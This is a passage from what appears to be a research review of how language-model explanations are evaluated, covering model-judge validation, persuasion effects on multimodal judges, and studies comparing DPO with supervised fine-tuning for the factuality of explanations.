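Raters also let one fault affect their judgement of others. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less true, yet raters marked them as less factual. If the same happens with explanations, the passage about oxygen on aeroplanes might lose marks for accuracy as well as relevance. Having different people rate different criteria should reduce this, though a first impression can still influence each person's rating.

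### Prompting and validating a model judge

A prompt for a model judge usually contains the task, the explanation, a definition of each criterion, any evidence, and a required format for the verdict. The judge may score one explanation at a time or compare two. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to obtain a score. Researchers can read off the probability that the judge gives to each score, or they can have it reason in writing before scoring, repeat this several times, and count how often each score appears.

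Language-model judges are known to favour longer responses, score too generously and be influenced by the order in which two responses appear. Scoring each response in its own prompt removes the effect of order. Judges also tend to favour their own text, so researchers often choose a judge from outside the evaluated model's family.

Validating a judge means comparing its labels with human labels on a sample. Checking that the judge gives consistent ratings when repeated is not a substitute. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

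Agreement between judges and people depends heavily on the criterion. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of machine-written appeal judgments with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. The rank correlation was 0.77 for verdict consistency and 0.71 for logical reasoning, but only 0.45 for factual consistency, the lowest of the four criteria. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), most judges reached a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 at best with an expert on whether a rationale was sufficient, and these figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) left one criterion out of its official scores because the judge's kappa with people was 0.48 and people also agreed less with one another on that criterion.

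Some of these comparisons are biased in the judge's favour. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge agreed with people more closely than they agreed with each other. But the researchers compared the judge with the average of three people's scores, which contains less random noise than one person's score. A fair test would compare a single held-out person with the same kind of average.

Language-model judges can also exaggerate differences. On the same sample of work in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people gave GPT models an average of 3.52 and Claude models 3.40, while the judge gave them 3.85 and 3.56. The order was the same, but the judge's gap was more than twice as large.

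*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), a study of explanations of why a program fails a test, shows the importance of rare labels. Twelve people with a software background marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria, and three model judges did the same. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on every criterion except brevity.

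| Criterion | Judges' average agreement with people | Agreement of a judge that always answered "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Explains the cause clearly | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Suggests usable next steps | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Is brief enough | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The right-hand column shows the share of "pass" labels that people gave, which is also the agreement a judge would reach by passing every explanation. It equals or exceeds the judges' average agreement on every criterion. Grok-4.1-fast passed every explanation for usable next steps and had the highest agreement of the three judges on that criterion. Kappas calculated from the published shares are between about −0.02 and 0.16 for all three judges on all four criteria.

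So the apparent difference between brevity and the other criteria mostly reflects how often people answered "pass". The judges may still be good, but the sample contains too few failures to tell us much either way. A better validation sample would include many explanations that people had already found to be wrong.

Researchers can sometimes adjust a lenient judge. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge suggestions for improving interfaces and found that it accepted 43 per cent of the suggestions that people rejected. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.72 between human experts.

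Maia Polo and colleagues offer a statistical correction instead. They assume that a judge's underlying score is a multiple of the human score plus the effects of features such as length:

$$z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^\top x$$

Here $x$ lists the features and $\gamma$ gives their effects. Researchers can estimate both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from a small set of human labels, then subtract the unwanted effects. This brings the judge's ratings closer to those of people, including any faults in them. For example, if people overlook errors in assertive text, the corrected judge will too.

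### When a plausible explanation changes the verdict

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of an explanation by keeping the answer fixed. The judges were 14 models that can read images. Each received a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions involved medical images, charts and pictures that often cause hallucinations. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

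GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and the explanations, most of which were 80 to 100 words long. The judges saw each answer alone, with a plain justification, with the reasoning that had produced it, or with an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. In two control conditions, they saw the answer with vague filler or with the reasoning for a different question.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
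|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. Three language models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated how much rhetoric each persuasion technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered rejections. Explanations reversed even firm verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 36 to 39 per cent when they came with a plausible explanation and 10 per cent when they came with filler.

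The judges also accepted more correct answers, so it might seem that the explanations simply helped them. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out. It separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, $d'$, from its overall reluctance to accept, $c$:

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big]$$

$R_w$ and $R_c$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers rejected, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. At the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. When each judge was analysed separately, the fall in $c$ was statistically clear and the change in $d'$ was not. The explanations made judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, without making them clearly better or worse at telling the two apart.

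Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 per cent to about 56.5 per cent, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

The controls suggest that the content of the explanation matters, not just its presence. Filler made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning about a different question made them much stricter. The effect also appeared with explanations from another model, Gemini 3 Flash, and on easy questions. In a separate set of 70 questions, the judges answered 93 per cent correctly on average when asked directly, yet persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84 to 77 per cent.

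Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected *more* wrong answers in the main set when they saw explanations, though explanations misled Luna on a further dataset about locating objects in pictures. Explanations did the most harm to the judgements of the open models, which have 2 to 32 billion parameters. All the commercial judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the study doesn't show how well they would do at higher settings. Two instructions raised the rejection of wrong answers on average, though neither helped every judge. Asking judges to be conservative raised it by 25 per cent relative to the rate with persuasive explanations alone, and asking them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13 per cent.

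These judges rated answers, not the factuality of explanations, and they had to look at pictures. But there is still a clear risk in comparing training methods this way. If DPO makes a model's explanations more plausible, a judge may accept more of its answers even if the model is wrong just as often.

### A design that separates factuality from style

To find out whether preference training makes explanations more accurate, a study needs to vary what an explanation claims separately from how it is written. Researchers would have a supervised model and a DPO model, both trained on the same chosen explanations, explain answers to the same questions. They would list each explanation's claims in plain, uniform sentences, keeping causal links such as "because". Experts would check the lists against evidence without seeing the original text, so its tone couldn't influence them.

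The researchers would also rewrite each explanation in the other model's style, which produces four versions per question. They would have to confirm that the rewriting neither added nor dropped a claim. Hedges should stay with their claims, because a hedged claim asserts less. Lay raters would then score the four versions for accuracy, perhaps with results like these invented ones on a scale of 1 to 5:

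| | Written in the supervised model's style | Written in the DPO model's style |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model's claims | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| DPO model's claims | 3.5 | 3.9 |

A direct comparison of the two models would show a gain of 0.5, but the table shows that 0.4 of it came from style and only 0.1 from the claims. The experts' counts would show whether that 0.1 reflected a real improvement in accuracy. The experts should count true claims as well as false ones, because a model could make fewer false claims just by writing less.

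Each rater should see only one version of any explanation, because raters who see more than one will notice the rewriting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) took a similar precaution by never showing a student the same problem both ways when 19 students rated answers to 40 maths problems with or without a justification.

Researchers should plant errors in some of the explanations, in equal numbers in each style. For each style, they can then calculate $d'$ (how well raters tell flawed explanations from sound ones) and $c$ (how readily raters reject explanations overall) from the share of planted errors that raters catch and the share of sound explanations they wrongly reject. Comparing these values would show whether a style makes errors harder to spot or just makes raters more lenient. A model judge could replace the lay raters if it passed the same test in both styles.

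Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20 per cent of the supervised model's explanations contain a factual error. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experts would need to check about 200 explanations from each model. To detect a fall to 15 per cent, they would need about 900 from each. Using the same questions for both models should reduce these numbers somewhat.

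## Explanations trained with preference pairs compared with supervised fine-tuning

Published comparisons of the two training methods are much simpler than this design. In several, the supervised model was trained only on answers, or on different cases, so the models differed in more than their use of rejected examples. Others rated accuracy, clarity and completeness but reported only the average. Preference training usually raised the main score, but that score seldom measured factual errors.

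### The same explanations with and without rejected ones

Admoni and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether rejected examples help. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer commonsense questions and explain each answer five times. They then used LIME to estimate how much each word of the question had influenced the answer and each explanation. LIME repeatedly blanks out words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output's probability. For each question, they chose the explanation whose ranking of words by influence best matched the answer's ranking, and rejected the one that matched worst. They trained one copy of the model with DPO on these pairs and another with SFT on the chosen explanations alone.

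| Match between answer and explanation (× 100) | Untuned | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, average of five explanations | 18.2 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Rank correlation, worst of five | 5.0 | −3.5 | 7.9 |
| Rank correlation, best of five | 31.3 | 24.5 | 33.5 |
| Cosine similarity, average of five | 8.1 | 8.2 | 9.7 |

SFT cut the average rank correlation by 41.4 per cent, while DPO raised it by 13.0 per cent. The pattern was similar when the untuned model gave the answers and the trained model only explained them, so changes in the answers can't account for the difference between the two methods.

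Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast with rejected explanations is essential. That is a reasonable reading, but the fall under SFT is oddly large, because the model had written the chosen explanations itself and imitating them should have changed it little. Unsuitable training settings could also have caused the fall, and a comparison on one model and one dataset can't rule that out. Cosine similarity, which accounts for the size of each word's influence as well as the order, rose slightly under SFT when the trained model gave both the answers and the explanations, but fell by 6.6 per cent when it only explained the untuned model's answers.

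The benefit of DPO also varied between models. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B gained 9.7 per cent on the average rank correlation. Qwen2.5 7B barely changed, with the worst of five explanations going from 10.83 to 10.87 and the best from 36.98 to 37.02.

The labels depend on the method used to measure influence. Admoni and colleagues also ranked the same explanations with layer integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. The two methods gave the same top explanation in about 20 per cent of cases, and their top three overlapped by about 60 per cent. Two random rankings of five items would produce the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. As expected from such low agreement, training on one method's pairs mostly failed to improve the other method's scores.

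All these scores measure faithfulness to the model. To check other qualities, three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 for the untuned models and 2.88 after DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, stayed the same or rose slightly. Neither check would reveal a modest change in the number of false statements in the explanations, because the plausibility ratings were already near the maximum and concerned only how the explanations read, and TruthfulQA tests answers to separate questions.

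### Human ratings of fact-checking explanations

Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger human evaluation. They trained models to judge whether Hindi news stories are true and to explain the verdict. They took 10,000 articles from fact-checking websites, half about true stories and half about fake ones. The first paragraph of each article gives only the story, and the rest, which explains why it is true or false, became the chosen text. Fact-checkers rarely state that a true story is true, so GPT-4o-mini rewrote the explanations for true stories to say so at least twice.

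GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral 7B each generated rejected texts by giving a verdict with reasons based on the first paragraph. That paragraph was deliberately written without the evidence, whereas the fact-checkers had investigated the stories. The two texts in each pair therefore differ in the evidence behind them as well as in quality.

In one example, somebody had cropped a viral clip of the politician Rahul Gandhi to remove his immediate correction of a misstatement. Bansal and colleagues criticise GPT-4o-mini's explanation for not mentioning the cropping, but a model usually can't discover this from the opening paragraph. Training on the fact-checker's explanation rewards the model for reporting an investigation it never carried out. SFT on the same texts carries the same risk, and the experiments on unfamiliar facts suggest the risk is real.

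Three students compared 800 generated explanations with the fact-checkers' versions, without knowing which model had written each one. They gave scores from 0 to 5 for factual accuracy, capturing the fact-checker's reasoning, completeness and clarity. The published ratings are averages of these four scores. Hin-DPO is Bansal and colleagues' modified form of DPO.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B: rating | Gemma 2 9B: correct verdicts (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: rating | Llama 3.1 8B: correct verdicts (%) |
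|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.29 | 74.1 | 3.07 | 72.9 |
| DPO | 3.92 | 77.8 | 3.87 | 76.4 |
| Hin-DPO | 4.12 | 80.6 | 4.23 | 81.2 |

These are large gains. Better verdicts explain only a small part of the gain from DPO. Even if every explanation with a correct verdict scored 5 and every other one scored 0, Gemma's extra 3.7 points of accuracy would add only about 0.19 to its rating. The students also agreed with one another fairly well (rank correlation 0.71), and they very probably did prefer the DPO models' explanations.

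The averages do not show whether those explanations contained fewer errors. Gemma's gain of 0.63 from DPO is an average over four criteria. The total gain of 2.52 points could come from a small improvement in factual accuracy and a large one in style. Accuracy would have fallen by 0.48 if the other three criteria had each risen by a full point, though a fall is unlikely. Two of those three criteria also give higher scores to explanations closer to the fact-checker's text, which the models learned to imitate.

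The automatic scores can't settle the question because they all measure overlap with the fact-checker's explanation. For Llama, ROUGE-L was 27.5 after SFT, 28.7 after DPO and 31.2 after Hin-DPO. Bansal and colleagues used their own factuality score, Actuality, in training but did not report it for the trained models' explanations. They also don't say which texts they used for SFT, though they probably used the chosen explanations.

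### How the Hindi loss treats true and false text

Hin-DPO adds two scores to the DPO loss: Actuality, the share of an explanation's main claims that GPT-4o-mini judges true, and Finesse, the variation between repeated explanations of a story. Let $a_c$ and $a_r$ be the Actuality of the chosen and rejected explanations, and let $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ be the changes in their log-probabilities since the reference model. With $v$ for Finesse, the loss is

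$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{v + \epsilon}\,\big[(1 + a_c)\,\Delta_c - \max(0.01,\, a_r)\,\Delta_r\big]\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a number that the model learns during training. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen text with weight $1 + a_c$ and lowers that of the rejected text with weight $\max(0.01, a_r)$. A further factor, the same for both texts, multiplies the two weights.

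Bansal and colleagues present the second weight as a penalty on factually weak explanations, but it has the opposite effect. The more accurate a rejected explanation is, the harder the loss pushes it down. These are the weights for three rejected explanations of the swelling crisp bag:

| Rejected explanation | Actuality | Weight on lowering its probability |
|---|---|---|
| True but disordered | 1.0 | 1.00 |
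| One false claim in five | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Every claim false | 0.0 | 0.01 |

Other things being equal, training pushes the entirely true explanation down 100 times as hard as the entirely false one. The same weights appear in the gradient analysis in Bansal and colleagues' appendix, so a misprint in one equation doesn't explain the problem. Replacing $a_r$ with $1 - a_r$ would produce the effect that Bansal and colleagues describe.

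The error probably matters in practice. Because half the stories were true, many of the rejected explanations must have contained mostly true statements. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that lowering the probability of correct text can make a model lose knowledge it has just acquired.

Yet Hin-DPO received the highest ratings. One possible reason is that its loss always gives the chosen text a weight between 1 and 2, while the weight on the rejected text never exceeds 1. The loss therefore favours imitating the chosen explanation, much like DPO with an added supervised term, which should help keep that explanation probable. Hin-DPO also used a curriculum that started with the rejected explanations least similar to the fact-checker's and ended with the most similar. This curriculum improved the overlap scores for both models tested.

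In ordinary DPO, the constant $Z$ cancels because the chosen and rejected rewards have equal weight. Hin-DPO weights them unequally, so $Z$ does not cancel, but Bansal and colleagues' derivation omits it. Hin-DPO may still work as a training rule, but it does not follow from the Bradley-Terry model.

Finesse probably contributes very little, because it is an average over the whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1, and most tokens hardly vary. Its largest possible value for that model is about 0.00001. Unless $\epsilon$ shrinks to a similar size, $\epsilon$ alone sets the scale of the loss, and learning it amounts to learning a value of $\beta$. Adding Finesse to plain DPO raised Llama's ROUGE-L from 28.7 to 30.2, but the adjustable scale may have caused the gain, so it is poor evidence that the model learned to avoid hallucination.

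### Baselines that learned something else

Developers often have the right answers to questions but no written explanations. In *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with Llama 3 8B and four multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned the model on the correct options alone, then asked it to reason before choosing. Finally, they trained it with DPO on pairs of its own explanations.

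The researchers built the pairs in two ways. In the judge-ranked version, the fine-tuned model explained each question four times and the original model scored the explanations. The best explanation became the chosen text, and one of the others became the rejected text. The anchored version also used the correct answers. If the model got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, the chosen explanation had to come from a right attempt and the rejected one from a wrong attempt. If every attempt was wrong, the researchers gave the original model the correct answer and had it write an argument for that answer.

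A larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored the finished explanations on logical coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy, and the researchers added up the five scores. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original model, minus the percentage it lost.

| Test | SFT on answers only | Then DPO, judge-ranked pairs | Then DPO, anchored pairs |
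|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-Rat (algebra) | −15.6 | −13.9 | −4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | −26.4 | −3.2 | +3.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −30.9 | −5.9 | +6.9 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | −23.3 | −9.1 | −7.0 |

Training on answers alone lowered explanation scores on every test. DPO with anchored pairs recovered at least 70 per cent of the loss on each test. Judge-ranked pairs did nearly as well on two of the tests but recovered only 1.7 of the 15.6 points lost on algebra. The model that ranked those pairs answered only 47 per cent of the algebra questions correctly, so it may not have been able to distinguish sound working from unsound.

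These results do not show that training on preference pairs works better than supervised fine-tuning on explanations. The SFT model had been trained to choose options without giving reasons, so almost any further training on explanations might have led it to give reasons again. Fine-tuning it on the chosen explanations would have tested this, but Villa-Arenas and colleagues did not try it. The finding is useful mainly as a warning about training on labels alone.

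Villa-Arenas and colleagues provide slightly better evidence on accuracy than the Hindi study because they also plotted each criterion separately. Both DPO models scored higher than the SFT model on all five criteria, including factual accuracy. But the judge gave each explanation as a whole one of four grades for factual accuracy, from "unsatisfactory" to "excellent", and such a grade can easily fail to reflect a single false claim.

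Before preference training, Mu and colleagues taught their model to explain by fine-tuning it on reasoning about 2,000 medical questions without images. They then had it reason about 1,500 new cases with images, eight times each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the results. A chosen text had to reach the right answer, reason consistently, analyse the image, avoid hallucination and reflect on its own reasoning. A rejected text failed at least one of these tests, so an entirely accurate text could be rejected only because it didn't reflect on its own reasoning.

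| Correct answers (%) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: SFT | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: then DPO | InternVL3 8B: SFT | InternVL3 8B: then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | 25.2 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| MMMU-Health | 62.0 | 66.0 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| MMMU-Pro-Health | 36.4 | 38.8 | 43.4 | 49.0 |

Mu and colleagues state that their DPO stage reduces hallucinations, but these scores measure only whether answers are correct. Their only evidence about the reasoning is worked examples and an observation that DPO curbed "endless thinking". Some of the gains are also small. The MMMU-Health scores are all consistent with a test of 150 questions, so Qwen's 4-point gain would amount to six more correct answers. InternVL3's accuracy fell from 26.1 to 25.9 per cent on the part of MedXpertQA-MM that tests reasoning.

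The DPO stage also introduced images, which the SFT stage had lacked. When Mu and colleagues tried SFT on cases with images, it helped less than SFT on text alone. This makes it less likely that the images caused the gain, but the image examples used for SFT came from another model's reasoning. The comparison still needed is SFT on the explanations that DPO treated as chosen.

### Grounded detail and broader claims

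*Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to measuring hallucination. Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, asked live-stream viewers why they liked or disliked the stream. They kept 187,532 useful replies and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B to generate such reasons from video frames, the transcript, viewers' comments and a description of the stream.

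For DPO, the researchers sampled several reasons from the fine-tuned model for each of about 7,000 streamers' broadcasts. Model judges ranked the samples, and the best and worst formed a pair. The same judges scored both models from 1 to 4 on 5,000 cases with streamers neither model had seen in training. Grounding means that material from the stream supports the stated reason.

| Measure | SFT | Then DPO |
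|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 3.63 | 3.75 |
| Specificity | 3.07 | 3.32 |
| Coherence | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Overall quality | 3.15 | 3.33 |
| Similarity to the viewer's actual reply (maximum 1) | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Better grounding alongside greater specificity is encouraging, because in Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiment, added information came with slightly lower factuality on commonsense questions. In the study that found both improvements, the researchers scored grounding separately and told the judges not to let good writing make up for an unsupported claim.

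Still, the gain may partly reflect the judges' preferences. Their grounding scores differed from experts' by 0.19 on average. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over 5,000 cases, but a consistent preference would not, and DPO trains the model towards whatever the judges prefer. Similarity to what the viewer had written, the only measure in the table that did not come from the judges, did not change, but it is a coarse measure and could easily miss an extra unsupported detail.

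DPO brought the grounding score only to about the level of Qwen3-VL 8B, a newer general model of similar size that scored 3.73 without tuning, though the DPO-trained model's reasons were much more specific. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* also includes no comparison with a model fine-tuned further on the best samples alone, so the improvement could have come from the extra training on good texts.

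DPO made explanations broader in a study of film recommendations. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) looked for the films in a user's history whose removal would push the top recommendation out of the first five. The resulting lists often contained more than ten films. A language model received the years and genres of up to 20 listed films, along with a sample of the user's other films, and wrote a summary such as "adventure romances from 1995".

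They measured correctness as the match between the summary and the films that had affected the recommendation. This tests whether the summary is faithful to the recommender, rather than to the language model that wrote it. Informativeness was the same match minus the match with the user's other films, so a summary that matched all the films equally scored zero. Model judges labelled the training pairs, while separate classifiers trained on human labels did the final scoring. This is a better precaution against rewarding the judge's biases than Kuaishou's researchers took.

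Cahlik and colleagues tested three language models with seven ways of finding the films, which made 21 settings. They compared DPO with untuned models and had no SFT baseline. These averages come from their published scores:

| Average over 21 settings | Untuned | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Match with films that affected the recommendation | 0.361 | 0.426 |
| Match with the user's other films | 0.231 | 0.273 |
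| Informativeness | 0.130 | 0.153 |
| Linguistic quality | 0.786 | 0.748 |

Correctness rose in 20 of the 21 settings and stayed level in the other, but the match with the user's other films also rose, by 0.042, about two thirds as much as correctness did. Much of the gain therefore came from summaries that fitted more films of every kind. In the clearest case, one model's correctness rose from 0.32 to 0.52, but its informativeness rose only from 0.11 to 0.13 and its linguistic quality fell from 0.86 to 0.59. Linguistic quality fell in 13 of the 21 settings, although the training was also meant to improve it.

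"Drama films from 1960s to 1990s" is safer than "adventure romances from 1995" because it covers far more films. An explanation of the crisp bag could be made safer in the same way by saying only that "conditions in the cabin" make it swell, which is true but tells the reader very little.

### Rewarding structure without pairs

None of these studies gives strong evidence that DPO improves coherence. Coherence scores had almost no room to rise in the Kuaishou study, and the Hindi study merged expression with its other criteria. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the structure of explanations an explicit goal when predicting Chinese criminal judgments. Their method, Juris Policy Optimization, has the model write responses to a case, uses a program to give each one a reward, and applies reinforcement learning to make those with higher rewards more probable. Despite the similar name,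 it is not a form of preference optimisation, because it uses no chosen and rejected texts.

Before this stage, they fine-tuned the model on explanations written by a larger model. Each explanation had four steps: extract the facts, find the relevant articles of law, determine the charge and set the sentence. The reward for the second stage was

$$R = 0.75\,R_{\text{legal}} + 0.0625\,R_{\text{structure}} + 0.1875\,R_{\text{consistency}}$$

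The legal term compares the predicted articles, charge and sentence with the court's decision, and checks the format. The structure term checks that all four steps are present and long enough. The consistency term estimates whether the articles suit the facts, the charge suits the articles and the sentence is typical for the charge.

The results for Qwen2.5 3B on recent cases show what each part of the reward does. PPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning.

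| Measure (maximum 1) | SFT | SFT, then PPO | JPO without the consistency reward | JPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge prediction (F1) | 0.847 | 0.869 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| All four steps present | 0.895 | 0.911 | 0.958 | 0.967 |
| Consistency between steps | 0.622 | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.791 |

Consistency rose by 0.169 over SFT with the full reward but by only 0.060 without the consistency term, so nearly two thirds of the gain depended on rewarding the quantity being measured. Better charge prediction is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because the predictions are compared with the court's decision, which is an outside standard.

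The program calculates consistency from the case facts and the predicted articles, charge and sentence, but it doesn't check the reasons the model writes between them. A model could invent a witness in the first step and lose no reward if its predictions were right and the step was long enough.

Kang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards are only proxies for legal reasoning. Three legal experts rated reasoning steps in 800 cases, and their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.64 to 0.72. This is good evidence that the scores track quality across ordinary outputs, but weaker evidence that they still do so once a model has trained to maximise them. The study has no DPO baseline, so it can't show whether training on pairs of explanations would have worked better or worse than training on direct rewards.

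### The comparisons side by side

Only Admoni and colleagues clearly gave SFT and DPO the same chosen explanations, and they measured faithfulness to the model. The Kuaishou study is the only one with both an SFT baseline trained on explanations and a separate published score for how well the evidence supports them. No study here combines such a baseline with a claim-by-claim count of factual errors. In the table, a fair SFT baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same chosen explanations that DPO used.

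| Study | Fair SFT baseline? | Factuality of explanations scored separately? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admoni and colleagues | Yes | No; faithfulness to the model | Average rank correlation 13.0% higher with DPO and 41.4% lower with SFT |
| Bansal and colleagues | Probably; SFT texts not specified | No; averaged with three other criteria | Human ratings out of 5 rose by 0.63 and 0.80 from SFT to DPO |
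| Villa-Arenas and colleagues | No; SFT on answers only | Yes; one grade per explanation from a model judge | DPO with anchored pairs recovered at least 70% of the quality lost in SFT |
| Mu and colleagues | No; SFT on explanations of other cases, without images | No; answer accuracy | Accuracy rose by about 0.6 to 5.6 points after DPO |
| *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* | Partly; SFT on viewers' reasons, not on DPO's chosen texts | Yes; grounding, scored by the judges that ranked the pairs | Grounding rose from 3.63 to 3.75 out of 4 |
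| Cahlik and colleagues | No; untuned models only | No; match with the recommender's behaviour | Match rose in 20 of 21 settings; linguistic quality fell in 13 |
| Kang, Liu and colleagues | Not applicable; no preference pairs | No; legal predictions, structure and consistency | All three measures rose after reinforcement learning |

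## Training on pairs ranked by factual accuracy

Few of the explanation studies counted errors, but studies of biographies, long answers and summaries usually did, using claim-level checkers such as FActScore and VeriScore. These studies also built preference pairs in which the chosen text was the more factually accurate one, so they give firmer evidence on whether DPO reduces false statements.

### Ranking by a fact-checker or by confidence

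*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) applied DPO to biographies of well-known people and to questions about common illnesses. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten biographies of each of 296 people. Any two biographies of the same person with different factual accuracy scores became a preference pair, which gave up to 45 pairs per person.

The biographies were scored in two ways. The first, FActScore, checked claims against Wikipedia. The second used no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The model's confidence was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one, and a biography's score was the average confidence over its claims. As described, this method doesn't check that the most common answer matches the claim, so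 a false claim about something the model knows well could still score highly.

The table gives the average numbers of true and false claims per response, according to FActScore.

| Model and task | SFT: true / false | DPO, FActScore pairs: true / false | DPO, confidence pairs: true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
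| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Training on pairs ranked by FActScore reduced the number of false claims in all four settings without reducing the number of true ones, so the models were not just writing less. Training on pairs ranked by confidence had more mixed results. It removed three quarters of the false claims from Llama 1 biographies but also nearly a quarter of the true ones, and it slightly increased the number of false claims in Llama 1 medical answers.

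FActScore both labelled the pairs and measured the result, so the models could have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues paid people to check Llama 1 responses against the relevant Wikipedia article and count the errors. By these counts, accuracy rose from 58 to 85 per cent on biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent on medical questions. FActScore showed a similar gain on biographies and a larger one on medical questions (27 points, compared with 18), so most of the improvement it measured seems real.

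It is less clear that the rejected texts caused the gain in accuracy, because the SFT model had imitated all of the sampled responses, accurate or not, and nobody trained a model on the most accurate ones alone. The structure of the biographies did not obviously improve. The DPO models wrote simpler and more direct sentences, but Tian and colleagues give an example in which the biographies state accurate facts out of chronological order.

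### How better texts made a worse model

In a pilot study for *FLAME*, again with biographies and Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues tested whether texts generated with the help of Wikipedia, which should be more accurate, make better chosen examples. For each of 495 people, they generated ten biographies from the model's memory and ten with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then tested the trained models, without retrieval, on 183 other people.

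| Training | Chosen or imitated text | Rejected text | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieval | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | From memory | – | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | With retrieval | – | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | From memory, higher FActScore | From memory, lower FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
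| DPO | With retrieval | From memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

DPO on the model's own ranked biographies gave the best score of any trained model. Compared with SFT on the same kind of text, it added two true claims per biography and removed about one false one. Tian and colleagues found a much larger gain with the same model and the same kind of pairs. This may be because they used well-known people, while Lin and colleagues deliberately included obscure ones. If a model knows almost nothing about someone, all ten of its biographies will be poor, and ranking them can't supply the missing facts.

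DPO on the retrieval-backed texts made the model much less accurate. The chosen biographies scored 55.4, but the trained model scored 23.5 and made 59 per cent more false claims than the untrained model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the retrieved passages that were new to the model, which can also cause hallucination after SFT.

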